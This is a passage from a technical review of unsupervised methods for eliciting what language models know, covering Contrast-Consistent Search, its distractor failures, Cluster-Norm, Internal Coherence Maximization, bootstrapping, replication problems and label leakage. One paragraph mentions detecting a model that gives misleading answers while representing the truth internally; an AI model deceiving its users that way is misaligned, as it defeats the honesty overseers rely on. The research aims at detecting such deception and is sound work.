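Choosing a layer can add more label information, because CCS results can vary widely between layers. Burns, Ye and colleagues mostly used the last layer. Middle layers worked better in two of their models, but they could see this only by scoring against labels. Canavan and colleagues took the layer where CCS did best on GSM8K and used it in their later tests. Wen and colleagues reported the best result over layers and both directions. For a model with 32 layers, such as Llama 3.1 8B, this means choosing among at most 64 probes, which adds up to six bits of label information. For the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, it adds up to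 7.3 bits.

### Many features satisfy the loss

Burns, Ye and colleagues had argued that few other features in a model would have the logical structure of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of words, a probe can output h for the "Yes" statement and 1 − h for the "No" statement. The two probabilities add up to one and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero.

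Their second theorem covers uncertain probes. It shows how to turn any probe into another with exactly the same loss and any desired set of answers, by subtracting both probabilities from 1 wherever the answer has to change. The proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0. The original term favours low outputs, so a probe restricted to a constant output has its lowest loss at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

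These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. An original calculation suggests that a linear probe often can express them. Suppose a probe reads 4,096 numbers and trains on 600 questions in a single wording, with two statements per question. Setting its output for all 1,200 statements means solving 1,200 linear equations with 4,096 unknown weights, which is normally possible. Subtracting the averages rules out only the two cases in which every question gets the same answer. The probe can therefore produce any of the other 2⁶⁰⁰ − 2 sets of answers with a loss as close to zero as one likes. Burns, Ye and colleagues usually trained on about nine wordings at once, which restricts the probe more. Still, the loss alone may rule out very little, in which case the result depends on which direction training tends to find.

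Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features unrelated to the right answer. They used the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and two versions of the smaller T5, with 50 random starting points for each method.

- **A random word.** Half of the film reviews ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed", after the statement that the review was positive or negative. On Chinchilla, CCS fell to about 50 per cent accuracy on sentiment. From many starting points, it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.
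- **A stated opinion.** The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her view of the review, chosen at random. The probes mostly predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment.
- **An implied opinion.** Alice sorted texts by topic in a few worked examples, and always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, but they did well on other topics.

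The simpler unsupervised methods also failed the first two tests, but mostly gave correct answers in the third. The effects also depended on the model. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and its probes clearly tracked Alice's opinion only after the prompt repeated it several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe, which seems to detect Alice's stated opinion, could simply be detecting whether her word matches the last word of the statement. The information about sentiment was still there, because a probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout. But nothing in the unsupervised methods favored sentiment over the feature involving Alice's word.

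Adding a third number to each activation in the two-number example can show how another direction gets a lower loss than truth. The third number is 2 if the final word matches Alice's opinion and −2 if it doesn't. A weight of 3 on this number gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.002 and a loss of 0.000006, while the same weight on truth gives a loss of 0.0022. Both directions are perfectly consistent, but the opinion direction has larger values, so its probabilities are more confident.

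Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found the same preference in real activations. They trained probes on Llama 2 with one term of the loss removed. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87 per cent accuracy, the confidence term alone gave 81, and the consistency term alone gave 60. Preventing the always-0.5 answer in other ways did not make the consistency term work. A direction along which activations hardly vary gives probabilities near one half for every statement, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one without showing which is true. The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with high variance, which is why CCS often finds truth and why it can find a strong distraction instead.

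### Attempts at repair

Banana and Shed succeed even though both statements in a pair end with the same added word, which should cancel when one statement is subtracted from the other. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model can also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" followed by "Banana". Suppose that along some direction the gap between the "positive" and "negative" statements is 10 in the Banana prompts and 6 in the Shed prompts. The average gap is 8, so subtracting averages over the whole dataset leaves gaps of 2 and −2. These gaps separate the reviews by the added word as consistently as sentiment would.

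They remedy this by subtracting averages within groups of similar prompts. To find the groups, they average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the difference between a true and a false statement, and cluster the results. They then normalise the "positive" and "negative" statements separately inside each cluster. In the example, this subtracts 10 from the Banana gaps and 6 from the Shed gaps, leaving both at zero.

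With Mistral-7B, the method repaired much of the damage, though it stayed below what labels could achieve:

| Distraction in film reviews | CCS | CCS with clustering | Probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The top-principal-component method improved from 51 to 81 per cent with random words but only from 68 to 69 with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. In Mistral-7B, only a few probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and on three models the team could not reproduce the result with her implied dislike of companies. The critique therefore applies more strongly to some models and prompts than to others.

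Clustering helps only if the distraction divides the prompts into recognisable groups. It did not appreciably improve CCS in Canavan and colleagues' GSM8K tests, where a professor in the prompt named a numerical answer that agreed with one of two solutions. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the prompts did not form recognisable groups.

Clustering also can't separate a model's own judgement from its imitation of somebody else's. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS was more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt asked for a literal reading and careful research. Laurito and colleagues saw the same on a similar dataset. CCS scored 66 per cent with a plain prompt, 73 with those instructions, and 76 when the instructions came with a fictional Professor Smith. Clustering changed none of these figures by more than a point. It is unclear which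 prompt reveals what the model "knows", and choosing the one with the highest score requires labels.

Burns gave a different reply to the general worry, arguing that a model contains only a few features that behave like truth, so a user could list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this reply but doubt that there are only a few such features. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs is as consistent as truth is.

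The number of candidates may matter less than this exchange suggests, since ten bits are enough to pick one out of a thousand. It is harder to get correct labels for the questions on which the candidates disagree. A user can easily label questions that separate the truth from what a believer in astrology would say, but nobody has the labels that separate it from the opinion of the best human experts when the model is more accurate than they are.

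Schouten and Bloem replace the CCS loss with a calculation that compares how much activations vary along a direction with how much of that variation the two statements in a pair share. This gives a ranked list of directions and needs no random starting points. If the first direction scores far above the rest, the pairs probably differ in one main feature. If several directions have similar scores, the pairs have not isolated one feature, and the user can see this without labels. The datasets with less clear rankings were also the ones on which CCS results depended on the starting point.

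One of these was COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59 per cent there, and its best result from 30 starting points was 68 per cent. The top direction sorted the answers by whether they described something pleasant. For a host who served dinner, for example, it separated "His guests were gracious" from "His guests went hungry". The second direction identified the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Picking one of the top ten directions, and which end of it means true, takes at most 4.3 bits, so a ranked list could reduce a failed search to a choice among 20 options. A user would still have to make that choice with labels or by inspecting examples.

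### One direction or the whole model

In 2025, Wen and colleagues compared CCS with their own unsupervised method, Internal Coherence Maximization, in which the pretrained model labels its own data. The CCS figures are the best over layers and both directions. The figures for direct answers are approximate.

| Task | Asking the model directly | CCS | Internal Coherence Maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
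| GSM8K: is the mathematics solution correct? | 48% | 67% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 60% | 63% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 50% | 53% | 68.0% |

CCS found some signal on GSM8K, where the model's direct answers were no better than guessing. On the other two tasks it added only about three points, even when labels helped choose the layer and the direction. A missing bit of label information therefore can't explain the gap between the two methods.

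It's also possible that a different feature was more salient than the right answer, as with Alice's opinion, or that there was no good direction to find. A probe trained on correct labels from the same activations would help decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one. In the 2022 tests, such a probe beat CCS by 12.5 points, so on those tasks at least, CCS missed information that was present.

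A probe doesn't change what the model computes, which matters for the second explanation. Burns, Ye and colleagues note that CCS needs a model that can evaluate a statement and does so as it reads. A pretrained model that reads a mathematics solution followed by "True" may not have checked the working, because little in the prompt requires it. Examples in the prompt may change this, since even randomly labelled ones made models more accurate on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues' method includes other solutions and their labels in the prompt when the model judges each new one, then fine-tunes the model on the result, so the judgement can use all the layers. Running CCS on activations from prompts with examples would test how much of the gap comes from the lack of examples.

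A single direction is enough to read some concepts. On simple statements in Llama 2, such as which country a city is in or which of two numbers is larger, CCS was right 99 or 100 per cent of the time. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 54 per cent. Even for the simple statements, there were other directions with similar meanings. Schouten and Bloem found one direction for whether a statement about a city was true, another for whether it would be true without the word "not", and a third for whether it contained "not".

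A probe has one potential advantage over methods that rely on a model's answers. If a model learned to give misleading answers while still representing the truth internally, a probe might detect this from its activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues gave that as a main reason for developing CCS, but they had no deliberately lying models to test it on.

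## Letting the model label its own data

A truth probe can only use what a model has computed by the last word of a statement. In June 2025 Wen and colleagues instead had a pretrained model label a whole dataset and then trained the model on those labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels that fit together best according to the model. The results were so close to those from training on golden labels that the researchers suspected a mistake. The results held up when they reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels, and when one of them rebuilt it in separate code for another model.

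### Scoring a set of labels

ICM scores a complete set of labels, never a single one. Most of the score is mutual predictability. For each example, the model reads all the other examples with their labels and then predicts the label of this one. The score adds up the log-probabilities of the labels it was meant to predict:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)=\sum_{i}\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

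D is the set of labelled examples and θ is the pretrained model. The score is high if the labels follow a pattern that the model can infer from any of them and apply to the rest.

The other part counts contradictions. The function c is 1 if two labels break a simple rule and 0 if they don't:

$$\mathcal{I}(D)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}c(x_i,y_i,x_j,y_j),\qquad U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

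In a comparison task, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. The weight on predictability is α, and the search looks for the labels with the highest U.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements, for which the labels False, True, False, True win. Here is an example of the same shape with invented statements and numbers:

1. 7 × 8 = 54
2. 7 × 8 = 56
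3. Half of 30 is 20
4. Half of 30 is 15

Suppose that before a model sees any labels, it assigns probabilities to four patterns they could follow. It gives 40 per cent to labels that track correctness, 10 per cent to the same labels with "True" and "False" swapped, 25 per cent to "True" for everything and 25 per cent to "False" for everything. Under each pattern, each label has a 90 per cent chance of matching the pattern. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label given the other three.

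| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the rest | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True (correct) | 0.85 | −0.66 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.78 or 0.87 | −0.79 | 2 |
| False, False, False, False | 0.78 or 0.87 | −0.79 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False (reversed) | 0.73 | −1.27 | 0 |
| True, False, False, True (half reversed) | 0.15 or 0.24 | −6.74 | 0 |

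The half-reversed labels do badly because no pattern explains all four. The fully reversed labels are as consistent as the correct ones, and do worse only because the model associates the word "True" with true statements. Contrast-Consistent Search needed one bit of label information to choose between the correct labels and their reverse, whereas ICM uses the ordinary meaning of the label words.

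In this example, giving every item the same label scores almost as well as the correct labels, and it would score better with slightly different priors. If the model gave 30 per cent each to correctness, all-True and all-False, both constant patterns would score −0.68, against −0.79 for the correct labels. The contradiction rule is meant to block such solutions. When Wen and colleagues removed it, the search on Alpaca nearly always ended with one label for everything. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and accuracy fell only moderately.

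The penalty is too small to do this by itself. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50, and the double sum counts each contradictory pair twice, so the two pairs in the all-True row lower U by as much as a drop of 0.08 in mutual predictability would. They found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, and they added a step that removes them directly.

### Searching for the best set

With 2,560 solutions there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM builds up a good one step by step.

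1. It gives eight examples random labels and repairs any contradictions between them.
2. It draws another example, which may already have a label. An unlabelled example that a rule ties to labelled ones is about 100 times as likely to come up.
3. It shows the model the current labelled examples and gives the new one whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. If this creates a contradiction, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keeps the pair with the higher score.
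5. It keeps the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

The last step comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts some bad moves early on to avoid getting stuck. Under the published formula, T falls to about 1.2 after 2,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 points falls from 61 per cent at the start to 1.4 per cent.

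Starting the search with eight random labels worked well, which fits the finding that a model can learn what a task looks like from a few randomly labelled examples. With no labels, the model lacked context and did little better than guessing. Starting with a label on every example, whether random or the model's own first guess, often trapped the search in a poor solution.

Wen and colleagues also tried starting with eight wrong labels. On TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, accuracy fell only moderately. The step that repairs contradictions probably helps, since one correct label can overturn earlier wrong ones. The eight labels also soon become a small minority. Starting with golden labels was no better on average than starting with random ones, though results varied a little less between runs. The information therefore doesn't seem to come from the starting labels.

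### How close it came to correct labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they also used labels from GPT-4o, each the majority vote of ten answers.

| Task | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on the benchmark's labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
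| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca: which response is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's judgement per example) | 65.2% |

The gaps of about one point on the first two tasks are hardly larger than the variation between runs. Alpaca is different because each training label is one person's judgement, while the test answers are majority votes of four people. A model that labelled its own data came closer to the majority than one trained on individual raters' labels. Training on majority votes might have worked better still.

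Wen and colleagues compared prompts containing ICM's labels with prompts containing equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. The prompts with ICM's labels did substantially better on every task, which suggests that the tasks don't simply tolerate any set of labels with roughly the right accuracy.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same effect on opinions. They used ICM to predict how people in a given country or political party answer survey questions, and put the labels into prompts for Llama 3.1 70B. On questions from 13 countries, the model was 71.7 per cent accurate with ICM's labels and 71.2 per cent accurate with the true majority answers. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had scattered errors, it scored about eight points lower, no better than with no examples.

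This seems to contradict the arithmetic of noisy labels, in which random errors do less harm than systematic ones. That arithmetic applies to a learner that sees many labels and keeps the rule that fits most of them. A prompt has room for only one or two hundred labels, and models average poorly over so few, so each random error disrupts the pattern set by the others. ICM's errors don't disrupt it because they follow a pattern the model already expects.

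*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. ICM's labels were at least 81 per cent accurate for every model on a set of everyday questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a benchmark of four kinds of moral reasoning, fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked as well as fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks. The smaller Llama model's accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent on common-sense morality, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant. A model's concept of wrongness seems easier to elicit than its ranking of pleasures.

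They also report that ICM cut errors from 12 to 4 per cent on 8,094 statements that various groups have, or should have, certain human rights. This is weak evidence because the expected answer is always yes, so labelling every statement "yes" would get a perfect score. ICM's rules are meant to prevent the model from giving everything the same label.

### Why labels that fit together are often right

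Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why this works. They define the coherence of a set of labels by letting the model predict them one after another, each time with the earlier ones in view:

$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(y_n\mid x_n,\;\text{the labelled examples before }n\big)$$

For an ideal Bayesian model, χ is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, so −χ is the number of bits needed to encode them using the model. In the example with four statements, the correct labels have a joint probability of 27 per cent and take 1.9 bits. The reversed labels take 3.8 bits and the half-reversed ones 6.9. Mutual predictability is a closely related score that takes more computation because it conditions each label on all the others, including later ones.

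Seen this way, ICM looks for the labelling with the shortest description under the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the missing supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior". The search will find the right answers only if they have the shortest description.

Their main theorem covers a learner that has some golden labels as well. Suppose it would take b bits to describe the correct labelling, and the learner trades off fit to N golden labels against the cost of the labelling it chooses. With probability 1 − δ, its accuracy is then at least

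$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2G+2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}},\qquad G=2b+\log_2 e$$

This guarantee is loose. Even if the correct labels take only 50 bits to encode, a calculation from the formula shows that guaranteeing 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence requires about 21,000 golden labels. The theorem guarantees nothing without golden labels, and for that case Qiu and colleagues offer a conjecture but no proof. The theorem does show that the best guarantee of this type comes from the prior closest to the process that produced the data, and they argue that a pretrained model is the best prior available.

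### Guessing who wrote a blog post

The most direct test of the claim about labels is judging which of two blog posts was written by a man, because people are bad at this and so can't teach it to the model. Wen and colleagues took the posts from a public collection of blogs whose writers had stated their gender.

Five annotators from Upwork, a freelancing site, labelled 100 test pairs to measure human accuracy and 48 training pairs for use in prompts. All were native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. They were right on 60 per cent of the test pairs and 53.8 per cent of the training pairs. The model reached 80.5 per cent with golden labels, 79.7 with ICM's labels and 77.0 with GPT-4o's. It scored well below these figures with the annotators' labels in its prompt.

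The training labels carry at most 0.2 bits if they count as one set of 48, and about one bit if they count as five independent sets, one from each annotator. The published accuracy of 53.8 per cent is evidently an average over all five annotators, since it matches 129 correct out of 240 individual labels. A majority vote on 48 pairs couldn't produce it, because 25 correct answers would be 52.1 per cent and 26 would be 54.2. Wen and colleagues don't say how they combined the five labels for each pair in the prompt.

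If the prompt used the majority vote of five independent people, its 48 labels would be about 57 per cent accurate and carry 0.7 bits in total. Under any of these assumptions, the labels carry at most enough information for one yes-or-no choice. They may carry none, because chance alone moves the average of 240 labels by about three points, so 53.8 per cent is compatible with guessing.

The five annotators' errors were probably not independent. They read the same posts with similar ideas about what men write about, so a woman's post about football might have fooled them all. If all five always agreed, their 240 labels would carry no more information than 48. The labels would also best fit the wrong concept, which is what readers take for a man's writing rather than the author's actual gender. If the readers' concept matched all 48 labels and the author's actual gender matched 26, the labels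 would give about 13 bits of evidence for the readers' concept, by the same calculation as for the hurried marker. We can't tell how much this happened without the agreement rate between annotators, but it is a reason to expect a prompt of human labels to do worse than no labels.

So the 80 per cent came from pretraining and from the wording of the task, which is a direct question about which author is more likely to be male. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reran the task and got 75 per cent with no examples, about ten points higher than Wen and colleagues had reported, which strengthens this conclusion. They aren't sure why the numbers differ, though the prompt format may be part of the reason.

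Golden labels added three points in the rerun, which is good evidence that this task hardly needs labels. The result is weak support for ICM in particular, because asking the model a plain question already achieves most of the performance, and a single round of a much simpler method closed the remaining gap.

### A preference nobody could guess

ICM did no better than chance on the poems about the sun. Wen and colleagues had expected this, since they designed the task to be impossible without labels.

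Labelling the poems by whether they contain the word "sun" would be perfectly coherent, because it breaks no rule and a model that has seen a few of the labels can predict the rest. ICM doesn't find this labelling because the prompt is only about which poem is better. Even a search that did find it could only guess whether the poems with the word are good or bad, because nothing in the poems determines that.

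The model is missing only a modest amount of information. If the model gave the sun rule a prior of one in a million, about 20 clean labels could pick it out, and a sentence stating the rule would do the same. But some of that information has to come from the person with the preference. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, their summary of the work, that people still have to supply a task description or a set of principles, because the method gives only limited control over what the model ends up doing.

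In a comment on Wen and colleagues' LessWrong post, a reader who was replicating the work attributed much of the method's success to consistency and to words such as "truthfulness" in the prompts. This reader had asked the model to explain its labels as it assigned them. On TruthfulQA, the model described one group as factually correct or carefully qualified and the other as myths and oversimplifications. On a set of everyday moral dilemmas, it described a split between restraint and assertiveness. Such explanations may not reflect how the model chose its labels, but the second is what we would expect if the method finds the main difference among the examples when the task doesn't name a concept.

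A milder form of the problem arises when the task names the concept but the model knows little about it. In Mahbub and colleagues' survey experiments, ICM's labels helped a lot for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. For the three countries where ICM did worst, the researchers then ran the search again with four labels fixed to the true survey answers, choosing the questions on which the model was least sure of its own label.

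| Country | Four labels where the model was least sure | Four labels chosen by another active-learning method | Four labels at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 70% | 37% | 42% |
| Britain | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Indonesia | 61% | 54% | 54% |

The gain for Nigeria was 33 points. Four yes-or-no labels carry at most four bits, so they can't have taught the model what Nigerians think. More likely, the search had settled on a wrong but coherent set of opinions, and holding a few of the right labels fixed was enough to move it away from that set. The size of the gain may be partly luck, since these tests all used the same random seed.

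### Cheaper methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets to learn which part of ICM accounts for its results. These methods leave out the search for mutually predictable labels.

In bootstrapping, the model first labels a batch of examples with no help. A balanced sample of eight of those labels goes into the prompts for a second batch, and the second batch's labels go into the next prompts, 128 at a time. For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and labels the next 512 with its updated weights.

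The method also made the labels consistent. For each mathematics problem, it labeled as true the solution that the model rated most likely to be true and every solution with the same final number, and it labeled the rest false. If the model rated none of them as more likely true than false, the method labeled them all false. Consistency is simpler for Alpaca, because one of the two opposite claims about a pair of responses has to be true.

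| Method | Share of the gap to golden labels closed in prompts | Share closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistent labels | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. On GSM8K and Alpaca, once the researchers had made the model's own first guesses consistent, fine-tuning on them almost matched fine-tuning on golden labels. A likely reason is that a pretrained model may label nearly everything "True", and so score about 50 per cent, while still rating the right solution slightly higher than the wrong one. Keeping only the highest-rated solution removes the bias towards "True" and preserves the ranking.

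This supports the claim that such tasks need few labels or none, but weakens the claim that mutual predictability is what makes it possible. A researcher who mentored the follow-up project made the same point in a comment on the LessWrong post. Bootstrapping may still produce predictable labels as a by-product, since it chooses each label based on others, and Qiu and colleagues prove that a simple form of it approximates their coherence objective. The rules add information that isn't in the inputs, but it is general knowledge about the task, such as that a sum has one answer, and people can supply it without marking any solutions.

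The simpler methods also take far less compute. Wen and colleagues reported that ICM needs two to four steps per example. But in each step the model has to predict the label of every example already in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four Nvidia H200 processors to label 256 examples using ICM with Llama 3.1 70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues later used bootstrapping instead of ICM for this reason.

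### Trouble reproducing the results

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the published ICM code, with settings that its creators confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65 per cent, then gradually fell to 60. Other researchers reported similar problems to them.

The Alpaca run would have succeeded if the search had stopped at its peak, but finding the peak requires golden labels. Choosing one stopping point out of 256 supplies up to eight bits of label information, more than many of these tasks seem to need. A method described as using no labels must therefore also choose its stopping point without them.

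Mahbub and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, tested ICM on six models. They ran each search from eight starting points and kept the highest-scoring result, which requires no labels. For most of the models, ICM gave much of the improvement that golden labels would have given. With the smallest, OLMo-3 7B, it did worse than using no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues also warn that the settings may need adjusting for each dataset, which would be hard without labels.

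### A rule that may give answers away

On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule itself appears to contain label information. Each question has several answers, and the rule sorts them into groups that must share a label. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the groups came from the golden labels, so all the true answers to a question form one group and all the false ones another.

The paper gives the example of a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. Four of the listed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, share the same label. A model that knows London is a seat of government can therefore mark all four as false, whatever it thinks about Saint Petersburg. It could also do this without knowing any geography, because four different cities can't all be the biggest.

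The rule can supply most of the information in the labels. Labelling a question's m answers independently takes m bits. Dividing the answers into two groups supplies m − 1 of those bits, and the model only has to decide which group is true. For a question with five answers, the rule provides four of the five bits. Wen and colleagues deleted the labels from the data file for one of their checks, but this would not remove the information supplied by the rule if the groups stayed in the file.

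The leak can't explain the whole gain on TruthfulQA. Removing the rule made results only moderately worse in Wen and colleagues' own test, and random labels in a prompt added 13 points without any rule. But the leak may explain part of the nine-point lead over GPT-4o's labels. The recovery from eight wrong starting labels, tested on the same dataset, is also less impressive if the rule helped. GSM8K and Alpaca are better evidence that labels are unnecessary, since their rules don't require knowing the right answers.

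### When there are many more golden labels

All the comparisons so far tested self-labelling against golden labels on two or three thousand examples. Alpaca and GSM8K have more than ten times as many, and Shrivastava and colleagues repeated their tests with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained about ten points. The unlabelled methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50 and 55 per cent after one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse but didn't improve results. They did not run ICM itself at this size, which would have been difficult because of the compute it needs.

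They suggest that the larger training runs teach the model something new, while the smaller ones elicit what it already knows. This fits the fact that 30,000 golden labels can carry up to 30,000 bits from outside the model, while the model's own labels carry nothing it didn't already represent and repeat the same pattern of errors however many there are. So if training on the model's own labels works as well as training on 2,000 golden labels, this shows that the model already had the knowledge it needed to reach that performance.

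Wen and colleagues found a similar limit when training chat assistants. An assistant usually learns from a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of human raters. To train one without labels, they changed ICM to handle long conversations. The model labels all the data, and the method divides them into several parts. A copy of the model trains on all but one part and relabels the remaining one. When labels contradict one another, the method keeps the most confident one, and the cycle repeats.

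In the 2025 version of the paper, a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku and trained without human labels scored 75.0 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A version trained on Anthropic's high-quality human labels scored 72.2 per cent. An assistant trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised version. The human-supervised reward model for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged those comparisons. The publicly released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for far longer on far more data, won 92 per cent of comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant.

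The January 2026 revision based the assistant on Claude 4 Sonnet, and its reward-model results were more mixed than before. The reward model trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs of responses averaged 0.79 on RewardBench, six per cent better than with 512 human labels, but 5,000 human labels gave a better result than ICM. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of the test, one on chat and one on mathematics, where most reward models scored close to chance, including those trained on ICM's labels. The Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66 there, so those labels supplied something the model had not found by making its own answers agree.

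## When a wrong concept is the most salient one

A method that uses few or no labels picks up whichever concept is most salient to the model. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, that concept was close to the one the researchers wanted. The two differed when Farquhar and colleagues put a character's opinion in the prompt, and when the quality of a poem depended on whether it mentioned the sun, but those cases were artificial. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods with competing concepts that real data might well contain, such as political leaning.

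### Measuring which concept a model favours

One way to measure salience is to give a model examples that two concepts explain equally well, then test it on inputs where the concepts disagree. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. For example, if positive film reviews are labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labelled 0, the labels could mean sentiment or topic. The model then labels reviews where the two conflict, such as positive restaurant reviews. If it labels half of them by sentiment and half by topic, it favours neither concept.

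Both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, strongly favoured sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that compare two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features, such as whether the texts shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning.

Si and colleagues then tried to shift the models to the alternative concept. Without intervention, text-davinci-002 gave the answer that fitted this concept 30.5 per cent of the time, averaged over datasets. Replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones that fitted only the alternative concept raised the figure to 51.6 per cent, or roughly no preference between the two. If the model had treated each label as 90 per cent likely to be right, those eight examples would have multiplied the odds in favour of the alternative concept by 43 million. As with reversed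 labels, the model evidently doesn't weigh the labels in a prompt this way.

Naming the alternative concept in an instruction raised text-davinci-002's score by 24.2 points but lowered the original GPT-3's by 2.4. Unsupervised elicitation usually starts from a model like the original GPT-3, which was not trained to follow instructions, so a task description may guide it less than one would expect.

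### A professor's opinion on a mathematics problem

Canavan and colleagues assumed a user whose task is too hard for anyone to label. This user has a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of the task, and labelled examples of a much easier one. The methods receive no information about which misleading features the data contain, how many of the answers are right, or whether every question has an answer. Each method gives every claim a truth score without the model writing out any reasoning first.

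| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | How much more probable the model finds "True" than "False" | None |
| Prompt with random labels | The same, after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapped prompt | The same, after examples that the model labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and top principal component | Position along a direction found in the activations | Golden labels, only to choose which end means true |
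| Easy-to-hard probe | Position along a direction learned from comparisons such as which of two numbers is larger | Labels on the easy task |
| Ceilings: a prompt and a probe | As above | Golden labels on the task itself |

Most tests used Llama 3.1 8B. The one with unanswerable questions used the 70-billion-parameter version, and the one with malicious code used both.

The mathematics test used the GSM8K pairs, with an irrelevant feature added to one solution at random. Each prompt contained the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Adding a professor's agreement with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2.

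We can convert these losses into a measure of salience. Suppose a method gets 75 per cent of the unmodified pairs right, and on some share of the modified pairs it follows the added feature, which is right half the time. A loss of 10 points then means that it followed the professor on 40 per cent of the modified pairs, and losses of 5 and 2 points mean that it did so on 20 and 8 per cent.

Unlike the punctuation, a professor's answer in ordinary writing is good evidence of what is true, so using it can help a model predict text. The methods may therefore have found a concept of truth that includes expert testimony, when the user wanted the model's own check of the working. Without labels, the model's own arithmetic is the only evidence that this professor is right just half the time.

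### Asking for one concept and getting another

LIAR is a collection of statements by politicians and others from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues gave each statement two unrelated labels, one for whether it was factually correct and one for whether it leaned left or right. When the prompt claimed that the statement was politically left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than factual correctness, as they should. When the prompt claimed that the statement was factually correct, all methods except those that combined many principal components still gave answers that matched political leaning better.

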